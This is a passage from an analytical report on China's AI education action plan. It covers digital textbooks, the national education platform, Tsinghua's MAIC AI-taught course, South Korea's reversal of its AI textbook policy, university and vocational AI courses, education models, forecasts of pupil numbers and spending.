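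The pilots are at an early stage. In its guide to research topics for 2026, *教育部大中小学课程教材研究项目2026年度重大项目和重点项目选题指南*, the ministry was still inviting studies of the core features and functions of digital textbooks for schools. Another topic includes developing pilot digital textbooks for AI general education. Universities are slightly further along. Harbin Institute of Technology lists a book on communication circuits as a digital textbook among its 2026 projects, alongside dozens of titles without that label. Wang (2026) finds in *教育数字化转型视域下普通高校数字教材建设与应用的现实困境及突破* that digital textbooks at ordinary universities often fit courses poorly and that teachers and students are slow to accept them. No school pilot seems to have published results on learning yet.

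### The national platform

Schools would probably get many of these materials through the national platform. The ministry launched it in 2022, building on the websites it had used for remote lessons during the pandemic. It now combines four national sites with 32 provincial ones. By the time of the white paper in May 2025, it had a large stock of material:

| Part of the platform | Material |
|---|---|
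| Schools | more than 110,000 items |
| Vocational education | more than 11,300 courses |
| Universities | 31,000 courses |
| Lifelong learning | more than 2,000 courses |

According to the ministry's white paper, the platform had 164 million registered users and 61.3 billion page views by April 2025. That is about ten views a month per registered user over three years. Many of these views had nothing to do with lessons, because the platform also offers job advertisements, exam results and degree certificate checks. The ministry counted almost 700 million uses of the certificate service in 2024.

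The platform also has course materials for only some of the textbook editions that Chinese schools use, according to the description of its app, *智慧中小学HD*. Pupils who use other editions may find that the lessons cover topics in a different order. In one scheme, university staff and students used the platform's materials to help 252 rural schools teach the required subjects. They provided more than 10,000 hours of lessons, or about 40 hours per school.

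The ministry released an AI version of the national platform, "2.0", in 2025. Its test area (AI试验场) lets teachers and pupils try tools such as a maths problem solver and a question-setting assistant. According to Zhou Dawang, the official who presented the action plan, the platform's tools go through algorithm registration and a security assessment. These checks are meant to keep out illegal or unsafe content. They do not establish whether pupils learn any maths from using the solver, which could easily hinder learning if it gives complete answers.

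The best-known tool for pupils is Yuxiaomiao (育小苗), an AI agent whose name roughly means "raising little seedlings". Zhou said it had effectively supported teaching suited to each child, but Chen reports no user numbers or test results from the press conference. The white paper describes a similar function for maths and other subjects that draws up a study plan for each pupil and lights up points on a map of the subject as the pupil progresses.

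In a Hangzhou pilot, children at Binhe Primary School crowd around a classroom screen during break to question an AI "scientist" that draws on the platform's materials. Pupils in the city have asked it more than 420,000 questions and completed over 300 project tasks, according to Huanqiu's *世界数字教育大会闭幕 我国多项成果入选创新案例* (2026). Children seem to like asking questions, but the number of tasks is small for a whole city, unless it counts types of task rather than pupils' work. The project may therefore have been better at starting conversations than at getting children to investigate anything.

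The ministry has continued to expand the platform. According to China Policy's *six new AI education centres*, the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, told a planning meeting for 2026 that he wanted centres for school education, lifelong learning, research, international exchange, teacher development and administration. He also called for managing expectations. Chen (陈, 2026) reported in *2026年世界数字教育大会将发布《全球数字教育发展指数(2026年)》等八项成果* that in May 2026 the ministry announced an AI education service for other countries and a community for learners of Chinese.

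### How a smart MOOC works

China has put 97,000 MOOCs online since 2013, and people have enrolled in them 1.45 billion times. Most people who start a MOOC do not finish it. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in 2019 that only about 3% of participants completed courses from Harvard and MIT. Many of the others probably only wanted to look around, but some gave up because the same recorded video had to suit everyone and nobody was there to help.

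Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to solve this problem with MAIC, short for Massive AI-empowered Course. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From MOOC to MAIC*, describe a class with one human student, an AI teacher, an AI teaching assistant and several AI classmates. It works as follows:

1. A lecturer uploads slides. A model that can read text and images describes each slide and arranges the course's main ideas in a tree.
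2. Another model writes the lecture script and inserts actions, such as showing a slide, reading a passage or asking a question. The lecturer checks and corrects the result.
3. The lecturer can give the AI teacher a voice, a teaching style and extra reading to draw on.
4. The AI teacher delivers the lecture, and the student can interrupt at any time.

Four AI classmates keep the conversation going. The Class Clown livens up the lesson, the Deep Thinker raises harder questions, the Note Taker summarises, and the Inquisitive Mind asks about the lecture.

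A hidden program, the manager agent, chooses who speaks, because otherwise six agents might all answer the same question, or none might. It uses the material covered so far, the conversation and a description of every role to choose an agent and an action, such as having the Note Taker summarise or the teacher go on to the next slide. The system then waits, and the manager chooses again when the student writes something or a set time runs out.

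Yu and colleagues tested two parts of the system separately. Annotators gave the AI's lecture scripts an average of 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for scripts by human lecturers. But one of the four criteria was how closely the script matched the slides, so lecturers lose marks for adding an example or a story that isn't on the slides. The researchers also compared the manager's choices in 500 situations with those of experienced teachers and assistants, and concede that its accuracy was lower than they wanted.

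### What the Tsinghua trial measured

More than 500 student volunteers took one of two courses, on AI or on how to study at university, over more than three months. Yu and colleagues collected over 100,000 records of the students' activity. Students rated the AI teacher at 4.12 out of 5 for making the course's goals clear, but only 3.51 for feedback on their own strengths and weaknesses. The researchers suspect the feedback score was lower because every student got the same script, a weakness of MOOCs that MAIC was meant to remove.

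Many students also preferred not to talk. They chose MAIC's "continuous mode", in which the agents run the whole class and the student watches, much like a video lecture with several speakers. One student said that having to respond after every sentence was tiresome, and that the AI had once ignored a contribution.

When students did write, 61% of their activity consisted of asking questions or looking for information. Some said it was easier to ask an AI than to speak up in a lecture hall. Students who wrote more messages scored higher in tests, but keen students would probably write more and score higher anyway. Once the researchers allowed for scores in the first module, the number of messages no longer had a statistically significant link with final examination scores, but the length of messages still did.

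On average, 76% of students took each module test and 73% took the final examination. Both figures are far higher than 3%, but the students were volunteers at one of China's best universities, in a trial that researchers were watching closely. No group took the same course as a normal MOOC, so the trial can't show whether the AI kept anyone from dropping out. It also can't show that students learned more, because the gains in critical thinking that Yu and colleagues report are students' own impressions, as the researchers acknowledge.

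The January 2026 journal version, by Yu, Zhang-Li and colleagues, still relies on more than 500 students and 100,000 records. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) treats dropout, the original problem, as an issue in MAIC courses too, and describes a system that predicts which students will leave and tries to intervene.

A stronger test of AI in university teaching appeared in November 2026. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes over three terms. The researchers helped lecturers design AI tools for their own classes and found that students learned more. Their analysis of learning excluded classes that allowed AI in exams, so students could not have scored higher simply by using AI in the exam. The trial supports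 giving lecturers a say in the design, as MAIC does to some extent, but it did not test a course taught entirely by AI.

Lecturers have a smaller role in the newest version, OpenMAIC. It is free for others to adapt and can turn any topic or document into a class in which AI teachers talk, draw on a whiteboard and set quizzes, according to the chip company AMD. This makes courses much cheaper to produce. But the original system relied on a lecturer to correct the script, and a student who generates a class alone may not know enough to correct it.

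### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried to introduce AI textbooks much faster than China. In 2023 the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol extended the legal definition of a textbook to AI software and set aside 533.3 billion won (about $400 million), according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025). The software was meant to assess pupils and adapt lessons to them, starting with English, maths and computing.

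Opposition began before the launch. In October 2024 the heads of provincial education offices asked the ministry to slow down, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal*. The ministry dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and postponed social studies and science to 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). In December parliament voted to take away the software's textbook status, but the acting president vetoed the bill. The ministry then made adoption voluntary for 2025. The adoption rate in the first half of that year was only in the 30% range, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*.

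Teachers and parents worried about training, technical faults and whether the software worked. In a survey by the textbook association and publishers, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the software found it useful, while teachers who didn't use it were more than twice as likely to worry about pupils' literacy and concentration (Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025)). The publishers were selling the software, and teachers who disliked it would have been less likely to become active users.

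Funding was another problem. Schools rented the software by subscription, and officials expected the annual cost to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028. The four years would have cost 2.8 trillion won, or roughly $2 billion. State auditors found that the ministry had not estimated the budget properly and had not consulted the provincial education offices before telling them to pay, Asia Business Daily reports.

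On 4 August 2025, after a change of government, South Korea's parliament limited the legal definition of textbooks to printed books and e-books. Schools could still use the AI software as optional material (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'*, 2025), but they lost state funding for it. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported that use of the software would probably fall to 2–3%.

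Two publishers, Chunjae and YBM, sued over the earlier switch to voluntary adoption. A Seoul court dismissed the case in July 2026 without ruling on its merits, and the publishers considered appealing, according to Edaily's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). In August the court also dismissed Chunjae's suit over subscription fees, as Park Min-kyung (박민경, 2026) reported in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*. Several companies have cut developers' jobs. Visang, another education company, spent 37% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, though its sales and profits rose, Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026) found in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*.

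South Korea's education ministry now supports textbooks about AI that teachers help write. It has chosen 16 courses, and schools will start using the books in March 2028, according to its press release *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다* (2026).

### Could the same happen in China?

A sudden repeal is very unlikely in China, where no opposition party can win an election and reverse the policy. This gives Chinese companies and schools more certainty, but it also removes a way of stopping a bad product. Korean education offices and members of parliament could object publicly and force a change within a year, whereas in China the ministry would have to recognise a failure in its own programme.

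China is also less exposed to subscription costs because the national platform is free for schools, though cities that also buy commercial tools will have to keep paying for them. The five bodies leave much of the work to local authorities without specifying a budget, which is close to what the Korean auditors criticised.

The Korean publishers' main mistake was investing heavily in a product whose funding depended on its legal status as a textbook. Chinese publishers face a similar risk until they know who will approve the AI part of a digital textbook and whether it will count as a textbook. They have more time to find out, since China is only running pilots and has set no date for digital textbooks in every school.

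The doubts of Korean teachers and parents apply in China too. Chinese pupils can lose concentration on a tablet just as easily, and many of their teachers use AI rarely or not at all. South Korea put the software into schools nationwide before it had convinced the people meant to use it. China's pilots could avoid this if they compared classes using digital textbooks with those using printed ones, and the ministry published the results even when the printed books did better.

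## Universities, vocational colleges and the wider public

Chinese undergraduates in every subject take several common courses, such as English and political theory. In measure 2 of the action plan, the Ministry of Education and the other four bodies want AI to become a common course too, with separate materials for different disciplines. They also want universities to open and close degree subjects as AI changes industry.

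### AI as a common course

China Daily reported that universities "are required" to make AI a basic public course, but the Chinese text is weaker, as it is elsewhere in the plan. It uses the verb 推动 ("push for"), and the five bodies specify no credits, syllabus or examination. A university could therefore comply with a term of programming or with a few recorded lectures and a quiz.

Fudan University in Shanghai offers more than 100 AI-related courses, from general introductions to specialised subjects, and more than 13,000 students have taken them, according to its president, Jin Li. Students can combine AI with another subject in 41 dual-degree programmes. The first ten doctoral students to add a master's in AI all came from journalism and communication. China Daily's account of Jin's remarks does not cover teaching hours or assessment, so it is hard to judge from the enrolment figures how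 much AI the students learned.

Separate materials for each discipline make sense because AI makes different kinds of mistakes in each. A law student has to notice when a model has invented a court case, while a chemistry student has to know that a model trained on one family of compounds may fail on another. In March 2026 Beijing Institute of Technology and the technology company Huawei set up a laboratory where students combine AI with law, chemistry or embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines). Xinhua reports that they work with real situations and data, but its source is a vice president of Huawei, which markets such laboratories to universities.

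Fan and Liu (2026), in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025 and found that they favoured partial or optional AI teaching with practical training. Nearly half studied education and four-fifths were women, so they do not represent all Chinese students. The survey also gives a reason to make a course compulsory. Three-quarters had used AI to help write coursework or a thesis, and 26% felt it had weakened their independent thinking. An optional course would probably attract students already keen on AI and miss many who use it carelessly.

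### What the 600,000 students study

At the April press conference, Zhou Dawang counted nearly 2,000 master's and doctoral programmes "related" to intelligent science and technology, with more than 600,000 students and almost 100,000 graduates a year. According to Chen (陈), this was the only subject Zhou named. The ministry has made it a "first-level discipline", one of the broad fields in which Chinese universities award postgraduate degrees. Zhou did not list the programmes, and Chen's headline leaves out "related", so all of them seem to belong to the new discipline.

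The discipline of intelligent science and technology is fairly narrow. Harbin Institute of Technology expects its doctoral students in the field to do original research on AI, develop intelligent software and design large computing systems. "Related" programmes could include computer science, automation, electronics and many other subjects.

It is also unclear who the 600,000 students are. If they were all postgraduates, they would be about one in seven of China's roughly four million, which seems too many for AI. There are also six times as many students as annual graduates. With steady admissions, the ratio would be three for a three-year master's and four for a four-year bachelor's degree. Fast-growing admissions could explain the difference, and the ministry may have included undergraduates. The figures therefore do not show that China trains 100,000 AI specialists a year at master's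 level or above.

### AI agents and automated laboratories

In measure 9, the five bodies want AI to do some of the universities' research. They propose competitions to build AI agents for science, in which a sponsor publishes a problem and teams offer to solve it. They also want automated laboratories that design and run experiments and analyse the results. In a search for a better battery material, for example, software might propose 20 recipes, robots would mix and test them, and the software would use the results to choose the next 20. Such laboratories save the most time when each test is quick and a machine can measure the outcome. They would save less time on a crop trial, which takes a whole season.

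The five bodies also want wider use of an agent called Kejiaohui (科交汇), which matches university inventions with companies on a trading platform. A company might describe a pump that corrodes in seawater, and the agent would look for a university with a suitable coating. Zhou said Kejiaohui had made turning research into products more efficient, but Chen does not report how many contracts resulted. Li Liguo, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Youth Daily that universities also need patient investors to bring their "sleeping patents" to market.

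### Vocational colleges and employers

Measure 3 begins with an assessment of how AI affects vocational education. Colleges should then redesign older programmes and write training plans with companies.

A useful assessment has to cover the tasks within each job. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the day entering invoices, and AI takes over nine-tenths of that. The work for each client falls by 45%, but the number of bookkeepers may fall by less, because lower prices could attract small firms that previously did without a bookkeeper. A college can therefore be fairly sure that it should teach less data entry and more checking, but much less sure how many bookkeepers to train.

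In January 2026 Shanghai's education commission (上海市教育委员会, 2026) approved 11 new routes from a vocational diploma to a bachelor's degree. On one, students take a diploma in AI technology application at a publishing and printing college, then a degree in data science at Shanghai University of Electric Power. The commission tells the institutions to draw up the training plan but does not mention employers, whom measure 3 would involve from the start.

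It is too early to know whether these students will find work in data science. A diploma normally takes three years and the degree that follows takes two more, so students who started in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2031, after the action plan's deadline. Another route leads from mobile app development to computer science. AI can already write much of the code that beginners used to write, so colleges should assess this trade before recruiting many more students for it.

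Universities provide better examples of cooperation with employers. At Yanshan University, engineers from partner companies teach more than half of the six courses in a short programme on industrial control, according to Xinhua's *As AI reshapes jobs, China's universities race to patch up traditional majors* (2026). Most lessons take place in a laboratory with the kind of equipment companies use. Employers know which skills they lack, but they may prefer training on their own machines, which is less useful to graduates who work elsewhere. A college can reduce this risk by involving several companies.

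At Anhui Polytechnic University, local companies provide real problems for students in a short AI programme, and 85% of the 40 graduates from the first two cohorts (34 people) went on to jobs in related fields. Xinhua does not define "related" or say how many of their classmates found similar jobs without the programme. Students who volunteer for extra courses are probably more employable to begin with.

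### Micro-majors

The programmes at Yanshan and Anhui Polytechnic are micro-majors, which students take alongside their main degree. A micro-major usually has three to eight core courses, with classes in the evening, at weekends or during holidays. In March 2025 the ministry launched the "Double Thousand" programme to create 1,000 micro-majors and 1,000 vocational skills courses. By May 2026, a total of 1,433 universities had offered nearly 10,000 micro-majors to about 300,000 students, an average of roughly 30 per micro-major. Universities created almost ten times the target number of micro-majors in 14 months, so they may have relabelled some existing courses.

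Measure 4 adds AI to the programme. Students at China Agricultural University, including future vets and accountants, already learn to apply AI to their fields this way. Guo Haifeng, who studied mining engineering in Xi'an, took a micro-major that combined mining with AI and big data, and in his final year found a job he wanted. However, in a China Youth Daily survey, only slightly more than 60% of those who had taken such programmes said they had acquired new professional skills, which the courses are mainly meant to teach.

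Although measure 4 is about AI education for the whole of society, micro-majors mainly serve people already at university. The five bodies also encourage microcredentials (certificates for short courses), which would suit working adults better.

### Open University courses and credit banks

For other adults, the five bodies rely largely on free material on the national platform and on the Open University system, which specialises in distance learning. They want AI courses designed for "key groups" but do not name the groups. The Ministry of Education is more specific in its 2026 notice on degree programmes for adults. It encourages universities to open subjects such as AI, integrated circuits, childcare and care for the elderly, and others suited to industrial workers, rural migrants, veterans and disabled people.

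A credit bank keeps a record of what people have learned, so that a college can count it towards a qualification later. Suppose a warehouse worker takes a 32-hour AI course at the Open University and later enrols for a diploma in logistics. Assume that one credit stands for 16 hours of teaching and that the diploma requires 80 credits. The course could become credit as follows:

1. The worker passes a test, and the Open University certifies the result.
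2. The credit bank records the course's content, level and length.
3. When the worker enrols, the college compares the course with its own introduction to AI.
4. If they match, the college awards two credits, and the worker needs 78 more.

The third step is the difficult one. If the college's own course lasts 48 hours, it could ask for another 16 hours, accept the shorter course as an elective or refuse it. It may also doubt whether an AI course taken in 2026 still has any value in 2030. In April, the five bodies promised only to promote including learning results in credit banks. The State Council's June education plan went further, calling for a better system for certifying, accumulating and converting them. Neither document sets a conversion rule. Unless the college accepts the course, the worker must still earn all 80 credits.

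Adults can also gain qualifications through self-study examinations, without attending a university. The five bodies support new AI subjects in these examinations. Conversion would not be a problem, because candidates earn the qualification by passing its own exams.

### Graduates and jobs in 2026

A record of about 12.7 million graduates entered a poor job market in China in 2026, when more than 16% of young people were unemployed, according to Yang (2026), in *China’s universities cut 12,000 ‘obsolete’ degrees amid race to embrace AI era*. The official youth rate covers people aged 16 to 24 who are not students, so it misses many master's graduates, who are often 25 or older. The college-age population will not peak until 2032, so the pressure will continue.

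Demand for AI skills is growing quickly. The career platform Maimai found that AI-related job advertisements rose 8.7-fold year on year in the first four months of 2026, Xinhua reports. This may overstate the growth in jobs, because not every advertisement leads to a hire and employers may have added "AI" to the descriptions of ordinary posts. The almost 100,000 graduates in AI-related subjects are less than 1% of the year's graduates, so the common course and the micro-majors, which are open to the other 99%, could matter more for employment.

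Universities also cut or suspended 12,200 undergraduate programmes between 2021 and 2025 and opened 10,200, counting each subject at each university separately. Yang reports that the cuts fell mainly on the arts, humanities, foreign languages and management.

*38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* (Zou, 2026) reports that the ministry added 38 subjects to the national list in April 2026, bringing the total to 883. One of them is embodied intelligence, which nine universities are allowed to teach. Harbin Institute of Technology planned to admit 50 to 60 students in September and teach them largely through projects. If the other eight universities admitted similar numbers, about 500 students will graduate in 2030.

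### Choosing degree subjects by forecast

The best argument for state steering is that universities cannot see what their competitors are planning. If employers are short of programmers, hundreds of universities may each open a sensible number of places and together produce far too many graduates. A March 2026 commentary in a University of Jinan bulletin attributes a surplus of graduates in software engineering and statistics to "blind expansion". It recommends that the state publish warnings based on a national data platform that compares the supply of graduates with demand. Officials can also be right about the future, as when the Ministry of Education issued its plan for AI in universities in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT.

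But steering can cause the same surplus. The commentary also calls for the state to have universities open programmes in intelligent science and in low-altitude technology, such as drones, at the same time. If officials overestimate demand, all of these universities will make the same mistake, whereas some would probably have chosen other subjects without steering.

Small errors in forecasting demand for graduates grow over the years it takes to set up a degree. Zhang Duanhong of Tongji University told Xinhua that a new subject takes four to five years from planning to its first graduates. If an industry employed 10,000 specialists and officials expected 20% growth a year, they would plan for about 24,900 after five years. If growth turned out to be 10%, the industry would need only about 16,100, and about 8,800 people would have trained for jobs that do not exist.

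Companies now sell help with such predictions. Guangming Daily reports that 32 applied universities formed an alliance in April 2026 to bring their teaching closer to industry. The alliance's deputy secretary-general, Li Ying, co-founded a company that maps the skills industries need, and presented its services at the founding meeting. The company's maps may be useful, but the universities should check its past predictions against actual outcomes before closing a department.

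The State Council's June plan would also use actual employment results. It introduces red and yellow warning cards for graduate employment and links admissions more closely to jobs. Actual results are less likely to be badly wrong than a five-year forecast, but they still reflect the job market for people who enrolled four years earlier. Using them also gives universities a reason to count any temporary job as employment. A language department in a poor province might get a red card because of the local economy, while the same degree leads to good jobs in Shanghai.

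In a commentary on the new subjects, Chen Hongping (陈红平, 2026) argues that changing what universities teach involves more than adding some subjects and cutting others. Closing a department is hard to undo, because its lecturers leave and it may take years to replace them. A university can avoid some mistakes by keeping a broad degree and adding a micro-major, which requires predicting demand only a year or two ahead. Li Hongming of Heilongjiang University sees micro-majors as a testing ground and expects some to become full degrees. Micro-majors work less well for subjects that take years to learn, such as chip design, so the state and universities will still have to rely on forecasts for those.

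## Computing power, education models, planning data and money

Forecasting demand for graduates requires data from several ministries, and AI tutors need powerful computers. In measure 10 of the action plan, the Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies want the state to provide much of this data and computing power for the whole education system.

The action plan includes a national computing service for education that pools computing power, data, models and software tools. The China Education and Research Network (CERNET), which has connected universities to the internet since the 1990s, would link national computing hubs, companies and universities. Schools would not need their own AI chips, because a model running in a data centre with spare capacity would answer a pupil's question and send the answer to the pupil's tablet.

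Sharing computing power saves the most when users need it at different times. Suppose a province's schools need 1,000 AI chips from 8 am to 6 pm, and its universities need 1,000 for ten hours of research computing a day. If the schools and universities bought chips separately, they would need 2,000. If they shared chips and the research could run at night, 1,000 would be enough. Sharing between schools in different provinces would save much less, because China has a single official time zone and most pupils are in class at the same hours.

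The five bodies also want national collections of training texts for political education, academic subjects and research, and they want the state to organise the development of large AI models for each stage of schooling. They say this would avoid waste and "low-level redundant development". That makes sense for the texts, since schools in every province can use the same corrected explanation of fractions.

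Local authorities are still building their own systems. In July 2026 Shanghai presented a platform for schools that combines cloud computing, devices and AI models, Yicai reports. Chongqing's draft AI plan for 2026–2030 includes an education "digital cockpit" for officials. Ningbo plans a citywide teaching platform connected to its own "education brain", according to China Education Daily. Some duplication is useful because teachers can compare competing products, and because a bad explanation from a single national model would reach every school.

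### The ministry's 37 models

The ministry selected 23 education models and 14 models for particular academic fields in 2025, according to Chen's report from the April press conference, which does not name them. Zhejiang Gongshang University says its AI model for business, Shangxue Zhinao (商学智脑), is in the ministry's first batch of education models and is the only one from Zhejiang province, so it is probably among the 23. It specialises in trade, private enterprise, financial technology and the digital economy.

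The university says the model draws on "558T" of specialist data, presumably terabytes. As plain Chinese text, that would be about 186 trillion characters, far more than people have written about business, so most of it must be something else, such as video, scans or company records. The university also reports better accuracy and faster answers but gives no figures.

Several other universities have built models of the same kind, though it is unclear whether the ministry's 37 include them:

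- Zhejiang University has separate models for law, finance and accounting, according to Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s “Zhihai Series” LLMs for AI-powered Courses in Vertical Domains*.
- Central China Normal University has one for training teachers. The ministry picked it as a model case in a different selection, as the university reports in *“Shishuo Large Model” Selected as a Typical Case* (2026).
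- Beijing Normal University and the tutoring company TAL developed one that follows the school curriculum. More than 60 Beijing schools have begun trying it, according to TAL Education Group's *Beijing Normal University and TAL jointly developed the first foundational education model*.

### What makes a model educational

Developers usually start from a general model and train it further on textbooks, exercises and explanations by good teachers. They can also have it look up approved material before answering. To align the model with the curriculum, they link each topic to a grade and to the topics that pupils need to learn first. They train or instruct the model to give hints instead of complete answers.

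For example, in an old Chinese puzzle, a cage of chickens and rabbits contains 35 heads and 94 feet, and pupils have to find the number of each animal. A general model may well set up two equations, which a fourth-grader has not learned to solve. A model that follows the primary curriculum would suggest imagining that all 35 animals are chickens. They would have 70 feet, 24 too few, and replacing a chicken with a rabbit adds two, so there are 12 rabbits and 23 chickens. A model set up as a tutor would stop after the 70 feet and ask the pupil how many are missing.

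Schools can get some of this without a special model. The AI agents at Funan's high school, which respond to pupils by asking questions, run on general models. Further training is more likely to help with material that general models have rarely seen, such as thousands of pupils' wrong answers with teachers' corrections. If the state focused on collecting that material and testing models on it, it could leave much of the model-building to companies.

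### A base for testing products

Measure 11 provides for a national base where developers can test education products before schools use them widely. The Chinese term 中试 means a pilot-scale trial, the stage between the laboratory and mass production, though CSET's translation uses "demonstration base". The Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026) uses "Pilot and Test Base" for a similar facility in medicine.

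In April 2026 the ministry was still planning the education base. By October, Beijing's education commission planned to rely on a national base for schools in its AI teaching pilots, according to *北京市再添50所人工智能标杆校* (Li [李], 2026). The five bodies want the education base to provide shared products, such as maps of the knowledge and skills pupils should acquire, so that developers do not each have to make their own.

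Bases in other fields show how testing might work. At a medical base in Zhejiang, almost 300 senior doctors from 64 specialties are helping to design and supervise tests, Zhejiang Daily reports. The newspaper also describes a robotics start-up whose machine gripped objects perfectly in the laboratory but often missed on a production line. An AI tutor tested on adults' neatly typed questions could fail in a similar way when nine-year-olds use it in a noisy classroom.

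Education products are harder to test than medical ones. Doctors can check a model's diagnosis against a biopsy within days. The base could quickly check whether an AI tutor's answers are correct and suit the grade, but a trial to find out whether pupils learn more might take a whole term. Such a trial would delay the introduction of AI products, which the five bodies also want the base to speed up.

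Economic Daily published a commentary in November 2026 criticising the existing bases for overlapping roles and unclear business models. It advises regions with little industry to use a neighbour's base instead of building a full set of facilities, much as the five bodies advise on education models.

Beijing already has an online "supermarket" of education apps, with more than 30 products and 40 tools. It has had more than 30 million downloads, according to Beijing Daily's (北京日报) *市教委：北京1400余所中小学、183万学生实现AI通识课全覆盖* (2026). That is about 16 for each of the city's 1.83 million pupils, so the count probably includes updates, repeated downloads or users elsewhere. The count also doesn't show which apps help pupils learn.

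### From births to first-grade places

The "education brain" in measure 8 is a forecasting system that gathers data from schools and government departments. The five bodies want it to help them predict population changes, allocate resources and adjust degree subjects. A national platform would also compare the supply of graduates with employers' demand.

Pupil numbers are much easier to forecast than jobs, because the children who will start school over the next few years have already been born. Chinese children normally start in the September after their sixth birthday, so the September 2026 intake was born between September 2019 and August 2020. China's National Bureau of Statistics recorded 14.65 million births in 2019 and 12.00 million in 2020. If births are even across the year, the intake is a third of the 2019 total plus two-thirds of the 2020 total, or 4.88 + 8.00 = 12.88 million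 children.

The same calculation works for later years, with 10.62 million births in 2021, 9.56 million in 2022, 9.02 million in 2023, 9.54 million in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025:

| Start of school | First-graders | Classes of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 12.9 million | 320,000 |
| September 2027 | 11.1 million | 280,000 |
| September 2028 | 9.9 million | 250,000 |
| September 2029 | 9.2 million | 230,000 |
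| September 2030 | 9.4 million | 230,000 |
| September 2031 | 8.5 million | 210,000 |

The forecast leaves out child deaths, migration abroad and children who start school late, but these would change the national totals only slightly. China will need about a third fewer first-grade classes in 2031 than in 2026, and officials can calculate this with a spreadsheet.

Longer-term planning requires predicting births. A program that extended the 2024 rise in births would have forecast 10.06 million for 2025, over two million too many. Marriage registrations had fallen by about a fifth in 2024, which should have been a warning, but civil affairs offices keep those records. This is a good argument for the data network between departments that the five bodies propose in measure 10.

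Local forecasts are harder because families move, and different types of school can need opposite decisions in the same year. In 2023 Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, had 127,665 fewer children in kindergarten than the year before, but its primary schools admitted 82,252 more pupils, according to Guizhou's education department (贵州省教育厅). The primary intake was 691,482, while kindergartens had about 510,000 children per year group. Not every child attends kindergarten, so first-grade numbers will fall by less than this gap, but new primary schools built for the 2023 intake could soon have empty classrooms.

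AI could be more useful for deciding where to put schools. Software can combine housing plans, recent migration and travel times to compare thousands of arrangements of school locations. The results might show that closing a village school with 12 pupils would free two teachers and add 40 minutes to each child's journey. Officials would still have to decide whether the closure was fair to the children.

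The leadership has since become more cautious about AI in schools. Yicai reported that on 2 December 2026 the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council called for building up the national education big data centre and using it well, but for introducing AI steadily and prudently.

### What the authorities spend

The action plan sets no budget. The five bodies want universities, companies and society to contribute in addition to government money. They encourage authorities to buy services and want long-term state and private investors to fund education technology.

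Reuters reviewed more than 100 government procurement documents and found that authorities had committed at least $31 million in a year to AI classroom equipment, training and teaching platforms, or about 15 cents for each of almost 200 million school pupils. Reuters notes that the true figure is likely far higher, because the spending is scattered across thousands of local budgets and there is no official total. Procurement documents also leave out spending by private schools and parents, and many purchases too small for a public tender.

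A single contract shows how incomplete the Reuters count could be. In May 2026, Shanghai's teacher education institute invited bids for digital and AI teaching support services, with a budget of 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million), or almost 8% of the Reuters total.

The consultancy iResearch estimates that China spent just under $83 billion on education digitalisation in 2025, more than 2,600 times the Reuters figure. Digitalisation is a much wider category, which normally includes networks, whiteboards and administrative software. The estimate equals about 9% of the roughly 6.5 trillion yuan that China spent on education in 2023, so it can't refer mainly to AI. iResearch also says that generative AI projects make up 46% of AI education procurement. AI procurement is only part of digital spending, so the 46% share doesn't apply to the $83 billion.

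### Companies and running costs

The large technology companies earn money from schools in different ways. iFlytek sells finished products such as marking machines. Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models, but also sells cloud computing to run them. An Alibaba spokesperson told Reuters that the models and the company's Cloud for Youth Programme give students direct access to AI tools. Huawei makes AI chips and servers, and the online catalogue of the medical base in Zhejiang already lists cloud servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. Chongqing's draft plan requires Chinese products to replace at least 60% of core AI hardware and software by 2030, which would favour Huawei over foreign chipmakers.

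Huawei also distributes a research report on large models in higher education through its website. One of the report's recommendations is that universities upgrade their digital equipment, which Huawei sells.

Besides sales, companies can gain access to teaching and education data. In its 2024 work plan for AI in education, Beijing wants schools to open their teaching to AI firms to speed up innovation. In the city's Haidian District, two public institutes for teaching research and teacher training contribute their data to a teaching system called Zhiqi. According to Beijing Daily, Z.AI provides the model and develops the product, and its joint venture with Kaiwen Education updates and runs it. The district gets expertise that few education offices have. But it may find it hard to change suppliers later unless its contract lets it take the lesson plans and other data with it.

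The five bodies do not say who will pay to keep such systems running. A school that buys a service avoids the cost of servers but has to pay a bill every year. The computing itself need not be expensive. Suppose each of a school's 1,000 pupils asks an AI tutor 20 questions a day for 200 days, and each exchange uses 1,500 tokens, the short pieces of text that companies charge for. The school would use six billion tokens a year, which at two yuan per million would cost 12,000 yuan, or 12 yuan per pupil.

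Tablets would cost far more than computing. If each costs 2,000 yuan and lasts four years, 1,000 of them cost 500,000 yuan a year, before repairs and technical support. Free computing from a national service would therefore cover only a small part of the total cost, and poor counties would still need money for devices and for people to maintain them.

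## Recording and analysing classrooms

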